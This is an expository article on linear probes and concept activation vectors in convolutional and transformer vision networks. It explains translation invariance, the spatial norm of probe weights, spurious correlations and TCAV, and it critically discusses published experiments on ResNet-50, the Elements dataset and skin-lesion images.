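# Translation invariance and spatial alignment in probes on vision networks

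## What does a probe on a vision network read?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network, leaving the network unchanged. If a simple probe can predict from those activations whether a photograph contains a car, the activations carry that information in an easily readable form. Researchers often also treat the probe's weights as the direction that stands for "car" inside the network. In a vision network, the activations lie on a grid that roughly follows the layout of the image, so whoever builds the probe has to choose whether to give every position its own weights, merge the positions, or classify each one separately. This choice affects translation invariance, which means that the probe's output stays the same when the car moves, and spatial alignment, which means that the positions driving the output are the ones where the car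 is.

### The grid inside the network

A colour photograph is a block of numbers with three channels (red, green and blue), each as high and as wide as the image. A convolutional network turns this block into another block, layer by layer. Each layer has a set of small filters, often three pixels by three, and slides every filter across the whole grid, computing a weighted sum of the numbers underneath at each position. The weights are the same at every position, so each filter produces one channel of output, a grid of scores for how strongly a single pattern is present at each place. For one image, all the channels of a layer form a block of C channels by H rows by W columns, called the feature map, though some authors use the term for a single channel. Reusing the filters keeps the number of parameters small. According to *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a chapter of the online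 textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, a layer that turns a colour image into 64 channels with three-by-three filters needs 1,792 parameters, however large the image.

The grid usually shrinks as the number of channels grows. In ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier that many probing experiments use, a 224 × 224 pixel image becomes a 28 × 28 grid with 512 channels in some of the earlier blocks and a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels in the last blocks. The final feature map has 49 positions, each with a vector of 2,048 numbers, for a total of 100,352 numbers.

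How much of the photograph lies behind one of those 49 vectors? The region of the image that can influence a position is the position's receptive field, and it grows with depth. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived its width r for a simple chain of L layers:

r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1), summed over l = 1, …, L

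Here k_l is the filter width of layer l and s_l is its stride, the number of steps the filter moves at a time. Two layers of three-pixel filters with stride 1 have a receptive field of 5 pixels; if the first layer has stride 2, the field widens to 7. For ResNet-50, Araujo and colleagues computed a receptive field of 483 pixels, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image, so the vector at a car's door can in principle carry information about the road, the sky and the building across the street. Pixels near the centre of the field reach the position by more paths through the network, and measurements show that influence falls off from the centre in a bell-shaped curve, so a grid position still corresponds roughly to a place in the image.

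### A shifted object

If an image is blank except for a 2 × 2 patch of ones, a filter that compares every 2 × 2 window with such a patch gives a response of 4 where the window covers the whole patch. If the patch moves three rows down and two columns to the right, the 4 in the response grid moves by the same amount. This is translation equivariance, which means that the output shifts along with the input. It can be written as f(TX) = T f(X), where T is the shift, X is the image and f is the filter.

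Suppose we then keep only the largest number in the response grid. It is 4 both before and after the move, which is translation invariance, f(TX) = f(X). But we can no longer tell from this number where the patch was.

Dive into Deep Learning, the source of the patch example, links the two properties to the children's game "Where's Waldo". When Waldo moves within the picture, the answer to whether he is there (detection) should stay the same, but the answer to where he is (localisation) has to change. The same distinction applies to a probe for "car", which may detect cars well but localise them poorly.

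Convolutional layers are equivariant because they reuse the same filter everywhere. Weiler's *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance* explains that the converse also holds, so an equivariant layer must share its weights across positions. Real networks are only approximately equivariant. Equivariance fails near the image borders, where a shift pushes part of the content out of the frame, and a stride above 1 restricts it to shifts by whole strides. Neighbouring positions on ResNet-50's last feature map are 32 pixels apart, so when a car moves ten pixels, the activations change in value rather than just shifting across the grid.

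Equivariance is also easy to mistake for invariance. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Biscione and Bowers, who found that convolutional networks are not inherently translation invariant but can learn to be if the training data meets certain conditions. Until a later step discards position, the same car produces different feature maps on the left and right of an image, and a probe trained on those maps has to handle the difference.

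### Patch tokens and the class token

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which forms its grid differently. It cuts an image of H by W pixels into square patches P pixels wide, which gives N = HW/P² patches, or 196 for a 224-pixel image and 16-pixel patches. The model multiplies the pixels of each patch by one learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in the "Base" version), adds a learned position embedding to mark the patch's place in the sequence, and passes all the vectors through its layers. The vector a layer outputs for one patch is called a patch token. Arranged in the order of the patches, the 196 tokens form a 14 × 14 grid with 768 channels, which a linear classifier can use like any other feature map.

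In every layer of the transformer, self-attention lets the token at each position take in information from all the others, so the receptive field is the whole image from the first layer on. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that only the steps that process each token separately are local and translation equivariant. The position embeddings at first carry no information about the two-dimensional layout of the patches, so the model has to learn all spatial relations between them from data.

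The transformer also has a class token (CLS), a learned vector at the start of the sequence that doesn't correspond to any patch. It collects information from the patches through self-attention, and the network's final classifier uses its last state as a summary of the image. A probe on the class token can detect a concept but has no spatial grid for localising it.

### From a classifier to a direction

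Linear probes go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compared them to thermometers placed at many points of a network. Alain and Bengio trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict the network's own output classes, without letting it affect the network. In ResNet-50, the probes' error on held-out ImageNet images fell from 94% after an early block to 31% after the last. Later layers can't add information about the class, so the early layers must already have contained it, but a linear classifier could use it more easily in deeper layers.

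Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, replaced the output classes with concepts of the user's choosing. To probe for "striped", a user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network and records the activations z at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. Logistic regression, a common choice, computes a score and squeezes it into a probability:

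p = σ(v · z + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Training adjusts the weights v and the bias b to minimise the average of −log p over the images with the concept plus the average of −log(1 − p) over the images without it. Confident mistakes add the most to this sum. The points where v · z + b = 0 form a hyperplane that separates "striped" from "not striped", and v is perpendicular to it. Moving the activations along v raises the score more than moving them the same distance in any other direction. The vector v is called the concept direction, or concept activation vector (CAV).

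Often only the direction of a probe's weight vector v is meaningful. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes on ResNet-50 with 50 images containing a concept and 50 without it, far fewer images than the layer has activations. Logistic regression classified every training image correctly for all 148 concepts they tried. When a probe separates the training images perfectly, scaling up v always lowers the loss further, so no particular length is best, and the researchers rescaled every vector to length 1.

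A concept direction shows what one can read from a layer. Whether the network's output responds to it is a further question, for which Kim and colleagues devised TCAV, short for "testing with CAVs". Take a photograph x of a zebra, and let h(z) be the network's raw score for "zebra" as a function of the activations z at the probed layer. The directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(z) · v

gives the rate at which the zebra score changes when one nudges the activations a very small step along the "striped" direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is above zero. If the nudge raises the zebra score in 80 photographs out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.8. Only the sign matters, so a tiny increase counts as much as a large one.

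Any two sets of images will yield some direction, even two sets picked at random. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained the concept direction many times, typically 500, against different random photographs, and accepted a concept only if a t-test showed that the resulting scores differed from 0.5. This test catches directions that are unstable from run to run, but a stable direction can pass even if it represents something other than the labelled concept.

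### Three ways to feed a grid to a probe

The formula v · z assumes that z is a plain list of numbers, and a feature map is not one.

A flattened probe treats the feature map as one long list of numbers and learns a separate weight for every channel at every position, or 100,352 weights for ResNet-50's last feature map. A pooled probe reduces each channel to a single number, such as its sum, average or maximum over all positions, and learns one weight per channel, or 2,048 weights for the same feature map. A per-location probe also learns one weight per channel but applies the same weights at each position, so it returns 49 scores instead of one.

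If a flattened probe's only large weight is at the original position of the patch of ones, its score drops from high to low when the patch moves. The pooled probe's score stays the same, and the peak in the per-location probe's map moves with the patch.

Kim and colleagues explain in a footnote that they flatten a convolutional layer of width w, height h and c channels into a vector of w × h × c numbers. Much of the later work on concept directions adopted this method. Pooling is older. Alain and Bengio had found that the first layers of Inception v3 hold a few million numbers per image, so the parameters of a single probe took up gigabytes, more than the network itself. One of their remedies, which they used on ResNet-50, was to pool each channel over height and width. They also worried that a probe with so many inputs would merely memorise its training images.

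*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of more than thirty methods, describes a similar split among ways of finding concept directions. Some successors of TCAV averaged over positions to save memory. Net2Vec, which other researchers developed in parallel with TCAV, trained against outlines of the concept and read one position at a time in order to localise it. A later variant read small windows instead of single positions to give the probe more context. Saving memory and localising the concept are sound engineering reasons, but neither settles which design finds the direction closest to the intended concept.

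The available labels also limit the choice of probe. A flattened or pooled probe can learn from a yes-or-no label for each image. Schwalbe considers it hard to recover a concept's location from such image-level information, even with methods that trace which parts of the input mattered. Training a probe to localise a concept usually requires segmentation masks, which mark each pixel as belonging to the concept or not.

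### Broden, a collection with outlines

Many of the masks in this field come from Broden, the "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset". Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled it from five existing image collections for *Network Dissection*, to find out which single channels of a network match which concepts. Its 1,197 concepts include 11 colours and several hundred kinds of object, along with parts, materials, textures and scenes. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

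Broden labels textures and scenes only for the whole image, so researchers can use it to check whether a probe for "car" responds at the car, but not whether a probe for "striped" responds at the stripes. When Bau and colleagues merged the labels from their sources, they also dropped distinctions such as "left" and "top", so "left front cat leg" became "leg". Broden's vocabulary therefore leans towards concepts that mean the same thing anywhere in the frame, and a translation-invariant probe ought to do well on these.

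Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested 148 concepts, all of them Broden objects that appear in at least 150 images and fill at least 1% of the image area. To compare a mask with a feature map, they shrank the mask to the size of the map's grid. On a 7 × 7 grid, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, so an object at the 1% limit covers about half a cell.

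## Why can an accurate probe point at the wrong thing?

Photographs of cars usually show roads too, so a probe that responds to roads will correctly sort many photographs into "car" and "no car". Testing it on new photographs from the same collection won't expose the mistake. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call a feature spuriously correlated with a concept if it helps to predict the concept but is not causally necessary for it. The road is a spurious feature because a car in a field is still a car. Relying on roads may be harmless if we only want to sort photographs, but it matters when the probe's weights represent "car" in a TCAV score, because a high score could then come from the network's response to roads.

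### A hundred images and 100,352 weights

All 148 concepts turned out to be perfectly separable, as we should expect with probes this large. Requiring a flattened probe to give a score of exactly +1 to 50 images with the concept and −1 to 50 images without it gives 100 linear equations in 100,352 unknown weights. Unless one image's activations are a linear combination of the others', the equations have solutions, and the solutions fill a space of 100,252 dimensions. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) makes the general point that training data are linearly separable with high probability when dimensions far outnumber samples. Even if we assigned the labels by coin toss, we could still find a probe that classifies every training image correctly.

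A probe trained on coin-toss labels would be right only about half the time on new images, so accuracy on held-out images does rule out pure memorisation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used this idea to check probes on language models. They trained the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels and subtracted its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task, calling the difference selectivity. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that the representation encodes the target property. But a "car" probe that actually detects roads would also have high selectivity, because the activations do encode roads. Comparing it with a probe trained on random labels can't show that it uses the road instead of the car.

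The accuracy of a downstream classifier is also unreliable evidence that a probe points at the right concept. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied classifiers that predict an image's class from a list of concept scores. Replacing the concept directions with random ones still gave competitive accuracy, because with enough random directions the final classifier can reconstruct the original activations.

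### How training settles on a direction

When many directions separate the training images, the result depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where gradient descent ends up, which repeatedly takes a small step downhill on the loss. After t steps of logistic regression the weights are

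v(t) = v̂ · log t + ρ(t)

where ρ(t) becomes negligible next to log t. The vector v̂ is the shortest one for which y_i (v̂ · z_i) ≥ 1 holds for every training image i, with y_i = +1 for images with the concept and −1 for the rest. It is the maximum-margin direction, so called because its hyperplane keeps the greatest possible distance from the nearest training images. Each image pulls on the weights with a strength of roughly e^(−y_i v · z_i). As the weights grow, images far from the boundary lose their pull exponentially, until only the nearest ones steer. (The proof leaves out the bias b. Adding it as an extra constant input gives a slightly different margin problem.)

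The loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the probe's direction falls only like 1/log t, so halving the error left after a thousand steps takes about a million steps in total.

Adam, an optimiser common in deep learning, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that Adam tends towards a different margin, one that limits the largest weight instead of the length of the whole vector. Raising a small weight to that limit incurs no penalty, so the weights cluster at the positive and negative limits. With 100 training images, there is always a solution in which fewer than 100 weights lie strictly between the two limits. This would explain why Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues saw two peaks in the weights of their "flower", "horse" and "grass" probes under Adam, but a single peak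 around zero under stochastic gradient descent.

The direction Adam converges to can also vary. The proof ignores a tiny constant that practical versions add for numerical stability, and with that constant Adam would behave like gradient descent in the very long run. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) describes datasets on which Adam reaches the ordinary maximum-margin direction if it processes one example at a time. For their main experiments, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used the scikit-learn library without regularisation, so they got whichever separating direction its solver had reached when it stopped.

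None of these rules refers to the concept. For example, a layer might have only two features, one for car parts and one for road. An image of a car on a road has activations (1, 0.5), and an image of a living room has (−1, −0.5). The direction (1, 0) uses only car parts and classifies both images correctly with a margin of 1. Tilting it to (1, 0.5) widens the margin to about 1.12, so gradient descent gives the road half as much weight as the car parts. The margin that Adam maximizes is widest at (1, 1), which weights the two features equally.

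Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved a general version of this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. A maximum-margin probe will put weight on correlated features if these also separate the examples nearest to the boundary, even when the concept's own features classify every training example correctly. They studied text models, but the proof is about vectors, so it applies equally to images. A counterexample helps only if it lies close enough to the boundary. In the two-feature layer, an empty road at (−1, 0.5) brings the best direction back to (1, 0), but one at (−3, 0.5) has no effect.

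A probe can also give weight to a feature that is uncorrelated with the concept. If that feature shares noise with the car feature, subtracting it removes some of the noise and helps the probe separate the classes. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measured how far such distractors shift a probe's direction. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands and generated synthetic birds with interchangeable parts. Each image existed with and without the concept, so the difference between its two sets of activations gave the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, a linear classifier separated the images better than the difference between the two groups' mean activations did, but pointed further from the true direction. The comparison favours the difference of means, which estimates nearly the same quantity as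 the true direction, but the experiment still shows that a probe can separate images better while pointing in a worse direction.

Using more random negative images makes a probe's direction more stable, but not necessarily correct. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the variance caused by the choice of these images falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of images. If nearly every car in the positive set stands on a road, the direction can still represent a mixture of car and road.

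### Training a probe without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried to measure how much of an ordinary probe consists of such correlated features. For a concept such as "horse", they started with an ordinary probe trained on the usual 50 images with horses and 50 without. They ran it on more images without horses until it had wrongly accepted 50 of them. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives, labelled as horses, from the same 50 negative images. Finally, they tested both probes on 100 held-out images with horses and 100 without.

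The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy over the 148 concepts. The false-positive probes, which had no images of the concept in their training data, averaged 74%. Guessing would give 50%.

The weights were also similar, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62 between the two directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The researchers compare this with 0.44, the similarity between ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that share a room. Other pairs in their data are closer, such as "towel" and "toilet" at 0.50 and "countertop" and "toilet" at 0.54, but none reaches 0.62. The researchers conclude that a significant portion of an ordinary probe's predictive power comes from spurious correlations.

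### How much of the similarity is built in?

The second probe's training data was selected using the first probe. Every false positive scores above the first probe's threshold, because it was selected for doing so, and the 50 reused negatives score below it, because the first probe had separated its training images perfectly. The first probe therefore already solves the second training problem perfectly, so we should expect some resemblance between the two probes whatever the false positives show. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this general error circular analysis, or "double dipping", which means selecting data by a criterion inherently tied to the outcome.

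Reusing the negatives also makes the probes more similar. If three sets of 50 vectors are pure noise in a space with very many dimensions, their means A, B and C are nearly perpendicular and equally long. The directions A − C and B − C then have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, only because both contain −C. Real activations aren't pure noise and a logistic probe isn't a difference of means (although Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found the two nearly identical with ten training images), so 0.5 is not the right baseline for their experiment. But zero isn't the right baseline for the 0.62 either, and the sink and toilet probes are a poor comparison because each concept has its own set of negatives.

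The false positives for "car" were largely scenes with roads and buildings, and for "building" the sky seemed important. For "dog", however, the probe appeared to respond to features of living animals. These features are not spurious by the researchers' definition, because a dog has to be an animal. A false-positive probe for "dog" may therefore be accurate because it detects part of the concept, being an animal, rather than the context.

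The accuracy result still holds. A probe can reach 74% accuracy without training on any examples of the concept, so accuracy in that range is weak evidence of what the probe's direction represents. The study lacks the controls needed to show that context explains a large part of the ordinary probe.

As a control, one could train the first probe on randomly labelled images, collect the unused images that it accepts, train a second probe on those and measure the similarity between the two probes. This would show how much similarity the procedure produces without any concept. Using fresh negatives for the second probe would remove the shared term.

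To isolate context, the experimenter has to choose the images instead of using the probe to select them. One could paint the cars out of the car photographs, paint out patches of the same shape in the other photographs so that the retouching gives no clue, and train the second probe to tell the two groups apart. If its direction were still closer to the ordinary "car" direction than the random-label baseline, context would be the likely reason. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues have more direct evidence, since accuracy falls sharply on test images with swapped backgrounds.

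### Subtracting the shared part

If the false-positive direction captured only context, one could remove it from the ordinary direction. With both vectors scaled to length 1, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compute

v_cured = v_clf − (v_fp · v_clf) v_fp

where v_clf is the ordinary direction and v_fp the false-positive direction. The product in brackets is their cosine similarity, and what remains is perpendicular to v_fp. At a similarity of 0.62, the subtraction removes about 38% of the vector's squared length.

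To see the effect for "car", they used activation maximisation, which adjusts a random image until its activations match a direction as closely as possible. The images for the ordinary direction and the false-positive direction both contained vegetation and stretches of road. After the subtraction, the vegetation and road were far less prominent. Images for "palm tree", "television" and "windowpane" also became clearer. The evidence for the repair consists of such images, and they did not measure how well the repaired directions align with their concepts.

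The subtraction goes wrong if the false-positive direction contains some of the concept. Suppose this direction is (0.6, 0.8) in the two-feature layer, mostly road but partly car, because some of the false positives were lorries. The only directions perpendicular to it are (0.8, −0.6) and its opposite, so the repaired probe counts a road as evidence against a car. Kumar and colleagues proved that removing a probe's direction can similarly damage features one wants to keep. In their experiments on text, the damage grew with the correlation between the removed concept and those features.

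*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts many directions together. In photographs of celebrities, "beard" and "necktie" get similar directions because both tend to appear in pictures of men. The method adds a penalty for every pair of directions that aren't perpendicular. On average, the directions still separated their concepts almost as well as before, though "young" lost accuracy and "pale skin" gained some. Too strong a penalty ruined the directions. Unlike the false-positive method, this method also requires labels for the correlated concepts. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues doubt that such penalties achieve much unless many directions are trained jointly, because a high-dimensional space can hold a huge number of nearly perpendicular vectors.

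A simpler alternative is to put the false positives back into the training set with their correct labels, as hard negatives. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that subtraction is worth doing only if it works better than this, but they leave hard negatives to future work, so nobody has yet compared the two on their concepts. There is good reason to expect hard negatives to do well, because they lie close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it, where a counterexample can move the maximum-margin direction. The probe can then lower the weight of the road without giving up every feature that cars share with lorries. For concepts that act as confounders, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) makes a stricter recommendation, that the images with and without the concept should usually come from the same class so that other concepts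 stay out of the direction. For "car", this would mean comparing streets with cars to streets without them.

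## What does a probe learn when every position has its own weights?

Comparing streets with cars to streets without them helps keep the road out of a "car" direction, but the cars in street photographs are still mostly in the lower half of the frame. A flattened probe has separate weights for the upper and lower halves, so it can learn "car in the lower half" and still classify nearly all of these images correctly. Nicolson and colleagues call this spatial dependence. They also studied two other weaknesses of concept directions, that they can disagree between layers and that they can mix several concepts. They reviewed papers that use concept directions in medical imaging and computer vision, and found that almost none had checked for any of these three weaknesses. The few exceptions had trained directions at several layers, which doesn't reveal spatial dependence.

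### When does a direction depend on place?

A probe can pick up a concept's location only if the activations contain it. Nicolson and colleagues say that a layer represents a concept in a spatially dependent way if some function φ recovers the location from the activations:

φ(a_i) = μ_i for every image i that contains the concept

Here a_i is the activations of image i, and μ_i is the location of the concept in that image. Convolutional layers easily meet this condition because each grid position has its receptive field in a different part of the image. Nicolson (2024) adds in the doctoral thesis *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* that, because of padding and local pooling, networks are not translation invariant by default, even if they pool over the whole grid at the end.

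Their definition for a direction compares two places. A concept direction v is spatially dependent with respect to the locations μ₁ and μ₂ if

a · v > a′ · v

for all activations a from images with the concept at μ₁ and all activations a′ from images with the concept at μ₂. Read literally, this is strict. For a "stripes on the left" direction, the lowest-scoring image with stripes on the left would have to outscore the highest-scoring image with stripes on the right. In their experiments, Nicolson and colleagues compared the two distributions of scores instead, and took a clear separation between them as evidence of spatial dependence.

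### The spatial norm

To see which positions a direction relies on, one can undo the flattening. Nicolson and colleagues put the long weight vector back into the shape of the feature map, so that every position (i, j) has its own short vector v_ij with one weight per channel. The length of that short vector is the spatial norm:

S_ij = √(Σ_c v_ijc²), summed over the channels c

For ResNet-50's last feature map this gives 49 numbers, which make up a small heatmap.

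The norm matters for TCAV because the directional derivative is a sum over positions. If g_ij is the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations at position (i, j), then

∇h(z) · v = Σ_ij g_ij · v_ij

The norm of v_ij limits how much each position can add to this sum. A position with a norm of zero adds nothing, whatever the gradient there, and a position with a large norm can add a lot but may add little or nothing if the gradient is tiny or perpendicular to v_ij.

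Averaging the weights at a position can hide its effect, because positive and negative weights cancel. Suppose a position has two channels with weights 3 and −3 and gradients 1 and −1. The position adds 3 + 3 = 6 to the directional derivative, but its mean weight is zero. The norm of its weights is about 4.2. Nicolson and colleagues prefer the norm for this reason, and use the mean only as a supplement to show the sign of an effect.

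The norm discards the sign of the weights. If a probe has a single channel with weight 1 on the left and −1 on the right, the norm is 1 on both sides and the map looks even, but the same object raises the score on the left and lowers it on the right. An uneven map is good evidence that a direction's effect depends on position, but the effect can also vary when the map is even.

### Stripes on the left, stripes on the right

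It is hard to know what a correct explanation of a network would look like for ordinary photographs. Nicolson and colleagues therefore built Elements, a synthetic dataset whose images each contain several small shapes. Every shape has a colour, brightness, size, outline, texture, texture shift and position, and they can restrict which combinations occur. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares". A network can only classify these images accurately if it uses the right concepts, so they know in advance which concepts should matter for a class.

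The existing datasets considered for these experiments were unsuitable. Two of them put only one large object in each image, which rules out experiments on location. CLEVR, a well-known set of rendered three-dimensional scenes, takes about four seconds to generate each image, against 0.004 seconds for Elements, so making a new version of the dataset for each experiment is slow.

One of those versions shows why a known answer is useful. Every red shape in it was a triangle, but some triangles were other colours. The network trained on it recognised all 2,374 striped triangles among 5,000 test images, so it probably did not rely on redness. Yet "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", because the directions for "red" and "triangle" had become similar.

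For the experiments on location, the researchers trained probes on randomly selected negative images and on positive images in which the concept could appear anywhere, only on the left, or only on the right. They could not move the stripes in ImageNet photographs, so they greyed out either the middle or the edges of each image, which left stripes only at the edges or only in the middle.

The norms were highest where the concept appeared in the training images. When "red" could appear anywhere, the norm map averaged over 30 directions was even. When "red" appeared only on the left, the norms were high on the left and close to zero elsewhere, and the reverse held for "red" on the right. The ImageNet directions for stripes in the middle and at the edges showed the same pattern. The dot products agreed with the maps. Directions trained on left-hand stripes gave clearly different scores to test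 images with stripes on the left and on the right, and so did directions trained on right-hand stripes.

The ImageNet result is the less surprising of the two. If the same area is greyed out in positive and negative images, activations deep inside it hardly vary between images. A probe therefore gains almost nothing by putting weight there, which makes near-zero norms almost inevitable. In both experiments, though, the direction encoded location as well as the concept. If a user collects images of striped objects that happen to be on the left and labels them "stripes", the probe learns a direction for "stripes on the left".

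### One direction and the average of thirty

The even maps for unrestricted concepts are averages. Nicolson and colleagues examined single directions for "striped" in a late block of ResNet-50, each trained against a different set of random negative images. Every map was uneven, and the positions with large and small weights differed from one direction to the next, but the average over many maps was flat.

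We should expect uneven weights from a probe with separate weights at every position, because each weight depends on what a limited number of images happen to show there. For example, suppose a probe subtracts the mean activation of the negatives from the mean activation of the positives, and one channel is 1 where there are stripes and 0 elsewhere. Stripes fill every positive image, while each negative is a random photograph with a one in ten chance of showing something striped, such as a fence or a blind, at any given position. With 50 negatives, an average position on the 7 × 7 grid will have stripes in five of them. If we treat the positions as independent, though, chance will typically leave the emptiest of the 49 positions with about one and the fullest with about ten. The weight for stripes is then 0.98 at one position and 0.80 at the other, although nothing in the concept distinguishes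 them. With 500 negatives, the range narrows to roughly 0.87 to 0.93. A real layer also has many channels unrelated to stripes, and chance differences in those channels make the weights more uneven.

The average norm across training runs is flat because a position with a large norm in one run has a small norm in another, and no position has a large norm consistently. Nicolson and colleagues describe the irregularities as cancelling out, though norms are never negative and so can't literally cancel. The thirty directions that were averaged can all still be uneven across positions.

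A single probe's norm map is poor evidence about where the network represents a concept, because much of its pattern may come from the choice of negative images. Retraining with new negatives helps to identify that part of the pattern, because it changes from run to run, while anything that comes from the concept or the positive images stays. If the cars in the positive set are nearly always at the bottom of the frame, thirty runs with the same cars will all produce bottom-heavy directions, and their average will be bottom-heavy too.

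The purpose of the direction also matters. A TCAV analysis that follows Kim and colleagues trains many directions and averages their scores, so accidental lopsidedness should mostly cancel out. Wenkmann and Garreau found that this averaging is necessary even when each run has plenty of negative images, because a tiny change in the direction can flip the sign of a directional derivative near zero and so shift the TCAV score. Adding negatives made the directions more stable, but in most of their experiments the variance of the TCAV score levelled off. Averaging over s independent runs reduced the variance in proportion to 1/s, so they recommend many runs with a modest number of negatives for TCAV.

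Other applications use a single vector to add a concept to a network's activations or remove it from them, so any lopsidedness in the vector directly affects the result. For this case, Wenkmann and Garreau advise using as many negatives as is practical and taking the difference of means, which other researchers found to be about 46 times faster than logistic regression. Averaging the vectors from several runs should also shrink whatever part is due to the negatives. Nicolson and colleagues averaged the norm maps and not the vectors, so we can't tell from their experiment how many runs a balanced direction would need. Sharing one set of weights across all positions is a more direct remedy. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that flattened probes also need more training data because they have to learn the same feature separately at each position.

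### Using lopsided directions to test the model

Location-specific directions can also be useful. If a network's output depends on where a concept appears, a "stripes on the left" direction and a "stripes on the right" direction may get different TCAV scores for the same class.

This requires the activations to differ according to where the concept is, so that a probe can learn separate directions for left and right. It also requires the later layers to treat the positions differently, so that the gradient g_ij on the left is not the same as on the right. The direction for each side has nearly all its weight on that side, so its directional derivative mostly reflects the gradients there.

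Nicolson and colleagues tried this on a version of Elements with classes that depend on location, such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, TCAV scores were high for the general "striped" and "triangle" directions and for their left-hand versions. The scores of the right-hand versions often did not differ significantly from those of random directions. Scores also depended on location for the mirror class, "striped triangles on the right". They conclude that the network is not translation invariant with respect to stripes and triangles for these classes, which is a more specific finding than a general lack of translation invariance.

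This network had to use location to classify its images correctly, so the experiment shows that the test can detect a dependence already known to exist. On ImageNet, we don't know beforehand whether a class depends on location. Nicolson and colleagues give two classes, "anemone fish" and "spiny lobster", for which the edge and middle versions of at least one concept fell on opposite sides of the random baseline. They picked these as examples, so we can't infer from them how common the effect is among ImageNet classes.

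The test can also miss a real difference. Suppose stripes on the left raise a class score ten times as much as stripes on the right, but both raise it in every image. Both directions then have a TCAV score of 1, because the score depends only on the signs of the directional derivatives. Comparing their sizes would reveal the difference, if the two directions have the same length. Nicolson also acknowledges that all gradient-based methods measure sensitivity to a feature, not how much the network used it for its prediction.

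Nicolson and colleagues repeated the Elements experiment with ViT-B16, a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches. They took a version trained on ImageNet and trained it for another 50 epochs (passes through the data) on the location-dependent classes. The left-hand and right-hand directions again had different TCAV scores, but the scores varied much less than in ResNet-50. They call these results preliminary. The transformer may respond less to location at the probed layers, or the left-hand and right-hand directions may be harder to separate there. The TCAV scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

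The researchers also consider spatial norms unusable for transformers. Self-attention mixes the patch tokens, so a large norm at one token would not show that the direction depends on the corresponding patch of the photograph.

### Dark corners and rulers

Some concepts are tied to a particular part of the image. Photographs of skin lesions often have dark corners because the instrument's opening is circular. They may also contain a ruler, which can be on any side of the lesion. Both are potential confounders, since a network that classifies melanoma should rely on the skin. A direction for "dark corners" should have its weight in the corners, while the weight of a direction for "ruler" should be spread across positions.

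Nicolson and colleagues modelled their experiment on earlier work by Yan and colleagues, whose images are not public. They trained a ResNet-50 to separate melanomas from benign lesions on a public collection, where it reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). From a second collection, they took twelve clinical concepts that experts had labelled, such as irregular streaks. They labelled dark corners, dark borders and rulers themselves, by hand. For each concept, they trained 30 directions, with 70 images of the concept and different negatives each time.

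The probes for clinical concepts also had problems unrelated to location. With random negatives, they reached only 50–65% accuracy, which Nicolson attributes to many of the random lesion images also containing the concepts. Using images that experts had marked as free of the feature raised accuracy to 60–75%. But with these negatives, directions with opposite meanings, such as those for regular and irregular vascular structures, were often each other's closest match. The researchers suspect this happened because the two concepts share negatives, which also complicates the comparison between ordinary and false-positive probes. They concluded that neither set of clinical directions could give meaningful TCAV scores.

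The norm maps for the clinical concepts all had their largest values in the centre, where the lesions are. The collection requires photographers to centre them. A bluish veil over a lesion means the same thing when the lesion is off-centre, so this pattern comes from the way the photographs were taken and not from the concept. A norm map can't distinguish between these two sources, so the user has to know how people took the pictures.

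In the earlier layers, the norms for dark corners were high in the corners, as they should be. In later layers this pattern faded and the probes for dark corners and dark borders became less accurate, so the earlier layers seem to represent these two concepts better.

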